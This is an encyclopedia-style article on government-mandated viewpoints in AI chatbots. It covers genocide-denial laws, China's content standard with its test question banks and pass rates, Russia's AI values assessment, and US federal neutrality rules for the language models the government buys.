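# Legally mandated viewpoints in AI models and duties to disclose them

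## How a law comes to shape what a model says

A legally mandated viewpoint in AI is a position that a government requires developers to build into a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Governments can also require a model to stay silent or neutral on a subject. China, Russia and the United States have such rules, some in statutes and some in conditions on government purchasing. In many other countries, older laws on speech and history may also apply to chatbots. Users see only the finished answer, so these rules also raise the question of whether developers should tell them that a law shaped it.

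Historians outside Turkey and Azerbaijan broadly agree that the Ottoman Empire committed genocide against its Armenian population from 1915 onwards. The Turkish government denies it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Greek Cyprus criminalizes denial of 'Armenian genocide'* reports the government's position that others have inflated the death toll and that the victims died in the general unrest of the First World War.

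In April 2024 a guest on the Turkish station Açık Radyo used the words "Armenian genocide" while remarking that the authorities had banned that year's commemoration. Utucu (2024), in *Shuttered Turkish radio station denies licence was cancelled*, reports that the broadcasting regulator fined the station 280,000 lira (about €7,500) and ordered a five-day suspension. It later revoked the station's licence. According to the founder, this was because the station had missed the suspension dates. A joint statement published by Freedom House, an American democracy watchdog, says the original penalty was for incitement to hatred under Article 8 of Law No. 6112. In April 2015, by contrast, Cyprus's parliament made it a crime to deny the genocide, dropping an earlier condition that an international court first hand down a conviction.

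Turkey and Cyprus wrote their rules for human speakers, but a developer who applied them to a chatbot would need two versions. The Turkish version would avoid the word "genocide", perhaps writing of "the events of 1915", and the Cypriot version could never dispute that the events were a genocide. Models from rival countries have given similar answers, however. *Echoes of Power* (2025) reprints exchanges in which ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek both named the Ottoman Empire as the perpetrator, though the question ("Who caused the Armenian genocide?") already contained the disputed word.

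### One answer, three possible origins

Suppose a chatbot replies that the character of the events of 1915 "remains a matter of debate". That sentence could be a mandated position, meaning a stance, omission or wording that a law, regulation, government order or government contract requires. It could be developer policy, a rule that the company chose without legal compulsion, perhaps to avoid taking sides on issues that divide its customers. Or it could be emergent bias, a lean that comes from a model's data or training without anyone having required or intended it. A broader term, legal constraint, covers any change that a developer makes to a model's behaviour to comply with a particular jurisdiction's law, including changes that involve no viewpoint, such as refusing to produce child abuse images.

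Users cannot tell the origins apart, because each can produce the same words. Models often depart from the factual record without any known legal cause. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) compiled 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, paired each with a factual account and a documented revisionist one, and asked five models about them in eleven formats, from plain questions to museum labels. With neutral prompts, between 11 and 32 percent of answers failed to side with the factual account. The scoring scale runs from endorsing the revisionist version, through leaving out the worst facts and treating both accounts as equally sound, to mostly factual answers with some hedging. A censor might ask for any of the first few. However, Mistral-7B, a small French model, had the highest rate, above both Chinese-developed models in the test, so a high rate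 is weak evidence of the law a developer works under. The percentages are rough, because other AI models graded the answers and no professional historians helped compile the accounts.

A model's answers can also vary with the language of the question, even when no law is involved. *Same question, different history* (2026) finds that in disputes over who deserves credit for an invention, models give a claimant more credit when asked in that claimant's language, with no indication of whose version of history they are using. Someone comparing answers in two languages might well suspect government influence.

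A model's answers can comply with a law that did not shape them. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) found that 5 of 11 non-Chinese models, including Claude and GPT models, met the threshold for compliance with Chinese content rules on questions in Chinese. Those rules are unlikely to be the reason they did.

Comparing models somewhat narrows the possible causes of a restriction. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, separate "global censorship", the restrictions that major models share (on weapons instructions, for instance), from "local censorship", which appears in one model and not in most others. But their local category includes the effects of government policy, company policy and cultural norms, so it identifies unusual restrictions without identifying their cause. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses,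 a State Fears*, explain that the cause is hard to isolate because models from different countries also differ in their training data, architecture and developers' own choices.

How much a user notices depends on the form of the answer. A refusal shows that something is missing, while steering slants, omits or replaces facts to fit an approved account without refusing. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "hard" and "soft" censorship. DeepSeek's R1 model has both refused and steered. In examples from Naseh and colleagues, it declined to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, and it answered a question about Taiwan's independence movement with a stock paragraph declaring Taiwan an inalienable part of China. Outsiders can find and count deleted posts on a social network, as Liu and colleagues point out, but only the person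 who asked sees a model's refusal, and even that person may not notice steering.

### What laws demand, and with what force

The simplest demand is a ban on content. In 2021, Russia's parliament banned both public denial of the Soviet people's "decisive role" in defeating Nazi Germany and equating Soviet aims and actions with Nazi ones, according to Meduza's *Russian lawmakers adopt ban on publicly denying the Soviet people’s decisive role* (2021).

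Other laws require certain content. Russia's AI law, signed on 26 July 2026, creates two official statuses for models, "sovereign" and "national", and models with these statuses can receive state support. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) explains that a model with either status must pass an assessment of whether it conforms with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

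A government may instead demand neutrality or truthfulness. The US federal government, for example, requires the models it buys to be "free from top-down ideological bias". Even then, somebody has to decide which answers count as neutral. Other duties concern the system itself. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reports that from 1 March 2027 the Russian law will also require labels on audio and visual content from large models. Such a label gives the origin of the content but no opinion on it.

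Rules on what models say vary in legal force as much as in content. A statute binds everyone it covers, and the coverage can be wide. Russia's applies to models available to users in Russia that have at least one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which may bring in foreign developers. Statutes also tend to be too vague for developers to build to. No engineer can test directly for "spiritual and moral values", and the Russian law sets no procedure, so its practical meaning will depend on something closer to a technical standard. Kuteynikov and Popovets cite a report in the newspaper Vedomosti that the digital ministry is drafting the rules with the FSB (the security service) and the agency for technical security. Under the plan, a list of values from a presidential decree would become a benchmark, accredited laboratories would question each model and try to get round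 its safeguards, and the ministry would make the final decision. The government had not adopted the scheme by early October 2026. China already has a standard with test questions and pass rates.

A purchasing condition binds only developers that want the sale. *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, accepts that a government setting such conditions acts as a buyer rather than a regulator, but objects that undefined terms let it use its buying power to influence how companies handle ideology. This objection is stronger when the government is a larger customer. Xinhua notes that Russia's government will be able to require the exclusive use of sovereign and national models in its own information systems, which makes the values assessment a condition of selling to the state.

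An order from a court or regulator is narrower still, because it names one party and one act, as the decision against Açık Radyo did. But everyone else in the business can read the order and draw conclusions from it.

Officials can influence a model's answers through informal pressure, without using any legal instrument. In May 2024 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called the chatbot of the Russian technology company Yandex a "terrible coward" for dodging political questions, as The Moscow Times (2024) reported. The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot* treated the remark as a threat to the company's management. The same month Igor Ashmanov, a technology entrepreneur on the president's human rights council, complained about chatbots that offer children several versions of history, saying "The child should have one answer."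 If a company changes an answer after such remarks, the new answer is strictly developer policy, since no law compels it. But calling it a free choice would be misleading, and an auditor who looks only for statutes will miss it.

### Where a ban turns into a viewpoint

American law draws a comparatively clear line between protected and unprotected speech. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) list the kinds that the First Amendment does not protect: incitement to imminent lawless action, true threats, fraud, defamation, obscenity and child sexual abuse material. A model that refuses to write a threat or a fraudulent invoice takes no position on any public question. Outside those categories, a rule that targets or favours particular opinions is viewpoint discrimination, which the Supreme Court regards as the most "egregious" restriction on content. Whether a model's output counts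 as speech remains unsettled.

European law allows more, and a case about the Armenian question has tested how much more. Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, said in Switzerland in 2005 that the allegations of an Armenian genocide were "an international lie", and Swiss courts convicted him. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that the conviction violated his freedom of expression (*The Court delivers its Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Perinçek*, 2015). The judges did not rule on whether a genocide took place, which they said they had no authority to decide.

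The majority distinguished the case from Holocaust denial by its context. In states that experienced the Nazi horrors, they reasoned, denial implies antisemitism and anti-democratic ideology even when presented as research, so a ban on it works as a ban on incitement. Nobody had argued that Switzerland had a direct link to the Ottoman events. Perinçek had not called for hatred of Armenians, and the Swiss courts appeared to have censured him "simply for voicing an opinion that diverged from the established ones". Seven of the seventeen judges signed a joint dissent. Under the majority's reasoning, the same statement can be a crime in one country and protected opinion in another, which creates a difficulty for a model used in both.

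Supporters of denial laws have two serious arguments, that the laws protect the dignity of the victims' descendants and that they protect the truth. The Court agreed that the Convention protects that dignity, and the speaker of the Cypriot parliament said the 2015 measure allowed it to restore historical truths. But governments with incompatible accounts of history also claim to be protecting the truth. In a talk summarized by Baltic Worlds, the scholar Maria Mälksoo discussed laws in Ukraine, Poland, Latvia and other countries against denial concerning communist regimes alongside a 2014 Russian law that protects the Soviet Union's wartime image. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group reports that a court in occupied Crimea found the historian Enver Seitmemetov guilty under Russia's later ban on equating the Soviet and Nazi leaderships. Seitmemetov had said that Stalin's deportation of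 the Crimean Tatars deserved a tribunal like Nuremberg.

Accuracy does not show whether a position is mandated, either. If a Cypriot chatbot affirmed the genocide because the law left it no other answer, its position would be mandated even though it is true. A better test is which answers a ban still allows. A ban on threats allows every opinion, while a ban on one answer to a yes-or-no question allows only the other answer, a hedge or silence. People can usually stay silent without anyone noticing, but a chatbot is asked directly, and Yandex's experience suggests that officials may not accept a refusal.

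The dispute also covers laws that don't mention opinions. Colorado's AI law requires reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination but exempts systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The AI company xAI challenged the law in court in April 2026, and the R Street Institute argues that the exemption imposes the state's view of equity on developers.

### Where a developer can build the constraint in

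Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text. In post-training, they train it further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. They then build it into a product with instructions, filters and often a search tool. A legal constraint can apply at any of these stages. Some stages matter more than others for open weights, which are parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify.

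| Place | What the developer does | Does it reach a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes or adds texts before the model learns from them | Yes |
| Post-training | Rewards approved answers or refusals | Yes, though others can retrain the copy |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions before the user's first message | No |
| Source material | Limits what the product looks up while answering | No |
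| Input and output filters | Runs separate software that stops a question or replaces an answer | No |
| Blocking by country | Withholds the service, or serves another version, by location | No |

Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same parameters that hold a model's knowledge, and that the original training text had slants and gaps of its own. On this view, the common picture of post-training as a thin layer over a neutral core is wrong.

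Filters are separate from the model, and users can sometimes see their effects. *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a test in which the Policy Genome project asked Yandex's assistant Alice in English whether the massacre of civilians at Bucha in Ukraine was staged. Alice first answered correctly, then replaced the answer with a statement that it could not respond. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sensitive prompts to the Chinese model Qwen3 Max returned server errors, a sign that a filter had blocked them before they reached the model.

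Restricted source material shapes answers less conspicuously. Meduza's *A useless add-on* (2025) found that once Yandex's assistant could draw on Ruwiki, an online encyclopedia with pre-approved and censored content, it began to answer questions about Putin that it had previously refused, though only vaguely.

Blocking by country requires someone to decide which country's law applies. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests using location data, information about the user or the deploying company, and contract terms as signals. These can conflict, as when a Turkish user on holiday in Cyprus opens a German company's app. The paper leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make the final decision.

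*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that DeepSeek's constraints may spread far beyond China whether they come from training data, fine-tuning or filters, though filters affect only people who use the filtered service. Liu and colleagues distinguish enforcement in the serving software, which binds the provider's own service, from restrictions in the weights, which accompany every copy. R1 is subject to both, since DeepSeek's app adds filters and Naseh and colleagues found that the censorship persists when people run the model on their own machines. Owners of a copy can counter these restrictions. Lin describes groups that retrained or edited R1 until it answered the suppressed questions, with most of its ability intact. With closed models, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a restriction is in the weights or in a filter.

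Constraints trained into a model's weights can also pass from one country's industry to another's. According to Kuteynikov and Popovets, Yandex built one of its models from the weights of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, and the Russian bank T-Bank also builds on Qwen. A Russian product may therefore start with whatever constraints a Chinese developer trained in, before Russia's own values assessment adds any. According to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026), Moscow now hopes to sell its system of state-controlled AI abroad.

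## China: required values, test questions and pass rates

China has had written methods for testing a model's values since February 2024, while Russia has not yet settled how laboratories will do this. The Chinese methods implement a broader duty in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued these Measures with six other central regulators on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), and they took effect on 15 August.

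Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", twelve values that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, including prosperity, democracy, harmony and patriotism. The same paragraph prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also prohibits terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Four more paragraphs cover discrimination, intellectual property and fair competition, the rights of individuals, and transparency and accuracy.

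Many countries ban incitement and obscenity. The Measures' ban on harming the nation's image is much broader because it has no exception for true statements, which can harm a country's image as easily as false ones.

The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. For example, the rules apply to a bank's customer chatbot but not to its internal assistant. A company that sells access to its model through a programming interface (API) also counts as a provider. The rules apply to foreign services too, and if one breaks them, Article 20 directs the CAC to have other agencies take "technical measures" against it. The Measures do not mention open weights.

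Under Article 9, a provider is liable for its chatbot's answers as the producer of that content, much as a publisher is liable for its articles. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report it to the regulators.

### Filing and testing before launch

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define that phrase, but general chatbots clearly fall under it. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports that DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot are among the filed services.

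Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing", with one filing for the algorithm and another, through the CAC's provincial office, for the generative service. An application that calls another provider's filed model registers with the local office instead. According to the regulator's announcement, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had been filed and 955 applications registered by 31 October 2026. At the end of 2023 there were 64 filed services, according to Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. Applications already on the market must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

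*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, lists three documents that a developer submits: its rules for the people who label training data, its blocked keywords and its test questions. The developer tests its own model or hires an agency to do so. The authorities then get access to the model before its release and run their own tests, which may differ from the published ones.

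The published numbers seem to be a minimum. Bit Wise cites NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, as advising that provincial offices often expect higher scores than the written rules do. NetEase recommends 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, while the rules call for 2,000. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that puts the number at 20,000 to 70,000. According to the same report, companies also submit a separate set of between 5,000 and 10,000 questions for the model to refuse, and about half of these concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Woo reports in *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test* that specialized agencies now help companies pass.

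### The national standard, step by step

The written tests are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard follows a technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so some of the companies that take the tests also helped write them.

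Appendix A lists 31 risks in five groups, which match the five paragraphs of Article 4:

- content that violates the core socialist values (8 risks, from subversion and harm to the national image to pornography)
- discrimination (9)
- commercial violations (5)
- violations of other people's rights (7)
- inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medical information (2)

**Training data.** Before collecting text from a source, such as a website or an existing dataset, the developer checks a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning that it contains any risk from the first four groups, the developer may not use the source. The same limit applies to a second check after collection. A developer could therefore not use any articles from a news site on which 6 percent break the rules. Developers must then filter the remaining data.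 To assess the filtering, people inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of data, of which 96 percent must pass, and software inspects at least a tenth of the total, of which 98 percent must pass. Developers may use foreign data in a "reasonable" combination with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio.

During training, developers must treat the safety of the model's output as one of the main measures of its quality. The standard suggests fine-tuning on examples that people have labelled for safety, each of which a reviewer must approve.

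At least 90 percent of sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The standard defines output as what the model produces directly, without further processing, so a filter that replaces bad answers afterwards does not help a developer reach 90 percent. Developers therefore have a reason to train the constraints into the weights. TC260-003 already contained this definition when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, which may help explain why R1 still censors answers when people run it on their own machines.

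Appendix B describes how to carry out the tests. The developer builds four collections, each with a minimum size and a minimum number of items for each risk or topic.

| Collection | Minimum size | Sum of the separate minimums | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000 | 8 × 200 + 9 × 100 = 2,500 | None; weekly updates |
| General test questions | 2,000 | 17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130 | At least 90% of answers free of listed risks |
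| Questions to refuse | 500 | 17 × 20 = 340 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 13 × 20 = 260 | At most 5% refused |

For the general test, the developer draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people judge the answers. It again draws at least 1,000 for software to check, and the model must reach 90 percent both times. For refusals, people check the model's responses to at least 300 questions from each of the two banks. With samples of exactly 300, the model must refuse at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and may refuse at most 15 of those it should answer.

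The minimums for each risk account for only 1,130 questions in a general bank of exactly 2,000. The 17 risks in the first two groups need at least 50 questions each (850 in total), and the other 14 need at least 20 each (280 in total). The developer can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes, so the core-values group could make up anything from 20 percent of the bank (400 questions) to about 64 percent (1,270).

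The pass mark also applies to the sample as a whole, with no separate mark for each risk. If the core-values group has its minimum of 400 questions, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 200 of them. A model could give prohibited content in half of those answers and still reach the 90 percent pass mark if it made no other mistakes, although the official tests and the refusal test make this a poor strategy.

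### Does a model have to give the approved answer?

A model that refused every question would pass the general test with a perfect score, because a refusal contains none of the listed risks. The bank of questions that a model should answer prevents a model from passing this way. It must cover China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and "heroic martyrs" (people whom the state honours for dying in its service), as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

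This affects political questions because refusing, the usual way to avoid a banned answer, now also counts against the model. If a developer includes the question "Is Taiwan part of China?" under geography, an assessor could treat "no" as undermining national unity, and a refusal would use up part of the 5 percent allowance. The model could describe the dispute neutrally, but the developer cannot be sure that the assessor will accept this, so the official answer is the safest. Models have even less freedom in answering questions about heroic martyrs, because China made it a crime in 2021 to insult or defame them.

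Together, the two rules therefore push a model towards the approved answer. How strongly they do so depends on the test questions. The standard contains no questions or approved answers, so developers write the questions and the criteria for judging the answers. They can fill the geography section with questions about rivers and the history section with questions about dynasties, which a model can answer factually without offending anyone.

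A model could also refuse every question on China's political system and stay within the 5 percent allowance, if the bank has only the minimum number of questions on that topic and the model answers everything else. The minimum is twenty questions, or 4 percent of a bank of 500, so the model would refuse about 12 questions in a sample of 300, where the limit is 15. Developers of specialized models can leave out topics that their product does not involve, but must then add questions on those topics to the set that the model should refuse. A medical chatbot may therefore be expected to refuse history questions that a general chatbot must answer.

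Developers can also have their models refuse a political question. The standard's main text requires models to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. It does not define "extreme". If the Wall Street Journal's figures are right, developers prepare thousands of political questions for their models to decline, so models probably respond to much direct criticism of the Party with a refusal instead of an approved answer.

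The rules' wording has also become slightly less prescriptive. TC260-003 required providers to check users' input "so as to guide the model to generate positive content", and the 2025 standard drops that clause. But Article 5 of the Interim Measures still encourages "positive, healthy, and uplifting" content, and the standard requires technical measures to bring answers closer to "mainstream perception".

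The inference is thus strong only for questions that have an official answer and that the developer or the authorities have listed among those the model should answer. Even for these questions, the rules only require the model to omit certain content, and the developer chooses the words. The official tests before release might narrow that choice if the assessors compare answers with an approved text. The chatbots' behaviour is consistent with a mixture of both methods. *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Chinese chatbots often refuse political questions or echo official narratives.

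### What is binding and what is "for reference"

The Interim Measures are binding, but the standard is only recommended, as the "T" in its number indicates. Its main text nevertheless uses "shall" for the 5 percent limit on data sources, the 90 percent pass mark and the rule on which questions to refuse. Its two appendices, both labelled "for reference", contain the list of 31 risks, the sizes of the question banks and the 95 and 5 percent thresholds for refusals.

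In TC260-003 the list of risks was "normative", meaning that it formed part of the requirements. The 2025 document has a higher status as a national standard, but gives the list a weaker label. The label matters less than it seems to, because the main text defines the 90 percent pass mark by that list, and a developer cannot calculate its score without it.

In practice, developers have little choice but to follow the standard. According to its introduction, it supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation, and a public chatbot must complete its filing. TC260-003 had even less formal status, yet Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* lists it among documents that companies widely follow because regulators favour them. The word "require" in Woo's headline is therefore a fair description of how the system works, although no law requires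 2,000 questions.

TC260-003 let a provider use a measure other than those it prescribed if the provider explained the measure in detail and proved that it was equally effective. The 2025 text has no such clause. TC260-003 also required at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, to sign the company's self-assessment, which gave individual managers a reason to be cautious.

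### Enforcement and changes in 2026

Regulators punish breaches of the Measures under existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data protection. If those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticize the company publicly or order corrections. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious.

The enforcement cases that authorities publish mostly concern procedure. In September 2026 the CAC released ten cases, reproduced in 新华网's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026). A company in Jiangsu province had run two websites that passed users' questions to several models without a security assessment. Regulators warned it and ordered it to correct the problem. In Sichuan, regulators took a chatbot and image generator offline because it had neither labels on its content nor an assessment. Regulators did not punish a company for a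 particular answer in any of the ten cases.

The CAC also began a campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2026. The targets of its first phase included unfiled models and weak content filters. 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports action against more than 14,000 AI products and the removal of nine open-source datasets. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, and the developer Zhipu built a moderation system that rechecks conversations in which the user's intention changes over several turns. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) reports that in the second phase, regulators told the operators of four leading chatbots, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie, to check how well they detect and block content harmful to minors.

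Regulators probably check political answers mainly through tests before release, and the results are not public. The CAC's announcement names no rejected applicants and gives no test scores. These reports therefore don't show that regulators pay little attention to political answers.

The police have also inspected filed models. On 6 December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau published its assessment of that year's inspections, which appears in 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). The bureau found that most operators still concentrate their resources on making models "say fewer wrong things" and have no verifiable control over how people use the output and data. This finding suggests that developers take the content rules seriously, perhaps at the expense of other kinds of security. The bureau also said that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety,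 and that a company building on a filed model must complete its own registration and assessment.

CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the standard's "more stringent measures", given fierce competition and the speed at which companies release new models. It raises this doubt after describing the new provisions on personal information and copyright in training data. Chinese lawyers likewise told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and respecting copyright are difficult to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies may conceal forbidden data. The doubt is less persuasive for the political tests, because anyone with access to a model can ask it a question, whereas an inspector checking training data depends largely on the developer's own records.

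The main rules stayed in place in 2026, and the CAC was still filing services under the Measures in November. China has no single comprehensive AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. The state planning commission said in July that it would speed up work on one, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所. Separate measures for services that imitate human companions also took effect in July. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) describes duties that run from a service's deployment to its closure.

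Filing now extends to models that run on the user's own device. Apple's AI service completed a filing for tablets and laptops, according to a November headline on the page of 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). For such models, the standard requires a security module on the device, with a keyword list for filtering that updates whenever the device is online.

### The Chinese rationale and its critics

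Article 3 of the Interim Measures gives equal weight to development and security, and promises "tolerant and cautious" regulation. *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对* (杨, 李 and colleagues, 2026), a report on online content by scholars at Renmin University, develops this argument, describing a Chinese "middle path" between weak, development-oriented regulation in the United States and strong, safety-oriented regulation in the European Union. The regulators gave some ground to industry. The law firm Han Kun (2023) found the final Measures more tolerant of immature services and more encouraging of innovation than the April 2023 draft.

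Supporters can also point out that much of the list has little to do with politics. According to CSET, other countries widely recognize several of the risks, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information, but the guidelines on China's political system and history are specific to its "tightly censored" internet. Detailed tests also make clear what a developer has to do, which the phrase "core socialist values" does not. Geopolitechs expects this clarity to help the industry in the long run, despite the constraints.

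Critics object to the purpose of the rules. Reporters Without Borders says in its investigation *Controlling information in the age of AI* that three chatbots repeat the government's rhetoric on the one-party state and the country's leaders. Bit Wise calls political censorship the standard's "bottom line" because the keyword list and the refusal questions cover only the first two groups of risks.

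The numbers alone do not quite prove that, because nine of the 17 risks in those groups concern discrimination, and the core-values group also includes terrorism and pornography. The Wall Street Journal provides better evidence, reporting that about half of the refusal questions concern political ideology and criticism of the Party.

Chinese companies have complained mainly about cost. In an April 2024 article quoted by Bit Wise, Alibaba asked for looser control of training data, outside three "red lines" of national security, personal information and trade secrets, and accepted more restrictions on output in return. That would make good training data easier to obtain, but it would keep, and perhaps tighten, the limits on what a model may tell its users.

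## The United States: neutrality as a purchasing condition, and limits on compelled output

The US federal government sets conditions on the AI models it buys but, unlike China's government, has not prescribed values for every public chatbot. The main condition comes from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Under the order, the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas".

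All the order's examples concern race or sex. In one, an image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers because its developer had trained it to prioritize diversity. In another, a chatbot told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

Agencies may buy only language models built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's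 answers unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

That last rule covers only intentional judgments, so an accidental lean from the training data would not obviously breach it. It also allows a deliberate lean that users can see. The order requires agencies to accept disclosure of a system prompt, specification or evaluation as a way to comply. In theory, a vendor could sell the government a model with openly stated political commitments.

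### From principles to contract terms

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending and purchasing, 120 days to write instructions for agencies. OMB issued them three weeks late, on 11 December 2025, as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

| Subject | Rule in M-26-04 |
|---|---|
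| Coverage | Any large language model that a federal agency, military department or wholly owned government corporation buys |
| Exemptions | National security systems, free open-source models, and AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration |
| New contracts | Every request for bids or order after 11 December 2025 must include terms on both principles |
| Existing contracts | Agencies should add the terms where practicable, at the latest before they extend a contract |
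| Agency procedures | Agencies had to update them by 11 March 2026 and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles |
| Expiry | 11 December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise |

Despite the exemptions, OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to national security systems as far as practicable and expects them to check open-source models before use.

Agencies must state that the relevant requirements are "material" to a vendor's eligibility and payment. This lets an agency terminate the contract for default (the vendor's own failure) if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. It may also increase the legal risk of giving a false assurance of neutrality, because contractors who lie about material terms can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. Under the executive order, a vendor that loses a contract this way, after a reasonable time to fix the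 problem, must also pay for removing the model.

M-26-04 also requires agencies to collect documents such as usage policies and model cards from vendors. It restates the neutrality principle almost word for word but drops "such as DEI".

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to the department's contracting officers, contains a finished contract clause. The letter took effect on 8 May 2026, eight weeks after OMB's deadline. It covers AI systems in general, but only when AI is a predominant part of the purchase, so products such as Microsoft Office may be exempt. For now, it also excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run the national laboratories. Contractors must include the clause in subcontracts at every level.

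Under the clause, a model's default answers may not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless the user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. Contractors must test for systematic bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and recheck compliance every year. If the department finds material bias, the contractor must correct it at no charge. A contractor that still fails after written notice and time to fix the problem may lose payment, have functions suspended, receive a bad performance record or lose the contract. The clause does not mention removal costs, which the executive order directed agencies to include in each contract.

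The Energy Department's clause is stricter than the order in two respects. It prohibits systematically favouring a viewpoint whatever the cause, so emergent bias can breach it. It also makes no exception for disclosed bias. The order would seem to allow the vendor with openly stated political commitments, but that vendor would breach the clause. The vendor could point out that the letter's definitions repeat the order's milder wording.

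Neither OMB nor the Energy Department sets a pass mark for neutrality. An American contractor therefore has to guess how much bias a contracting officer will consider material, whereas a Chinese developer can calculate whether 90 percent of its sampled answers pass. The clause also leaves it unclear who writes the test questions, because it refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites".

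### Is required neutrality a viewpoint?

Supporters have good reasons to answer no. A duty not to favour any party restrains a left-leaning model as much as a right-leaning one, and the Energy Department's clause names no ideology. Users can still ask for either side's arguments. Public agencies serve people of all political views, and few voters would want a benefits office's chatbot to campaign at their expense. Federal law already restricts civil servants' partisan activity for similar reasons.

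The executive order, however, names only one doctrine, DEI, and no opposing ones. It counts a model's use of ideas such as systemic racism, unconscious bias and critical race theory as DEI, though some of these are subjects of research as well as political slogans. Suppose a housing official asks a model why banks reject applicants from two ethnic groups at different rates. If the model includes unconscious bias among the possible causes, it has incorporated a concept on the order's list. The model can still give that answer, but doing so carries a risk for the vendor that leaving the concept out does not. OMB's shorter wording reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because the memorandum still implements the order.

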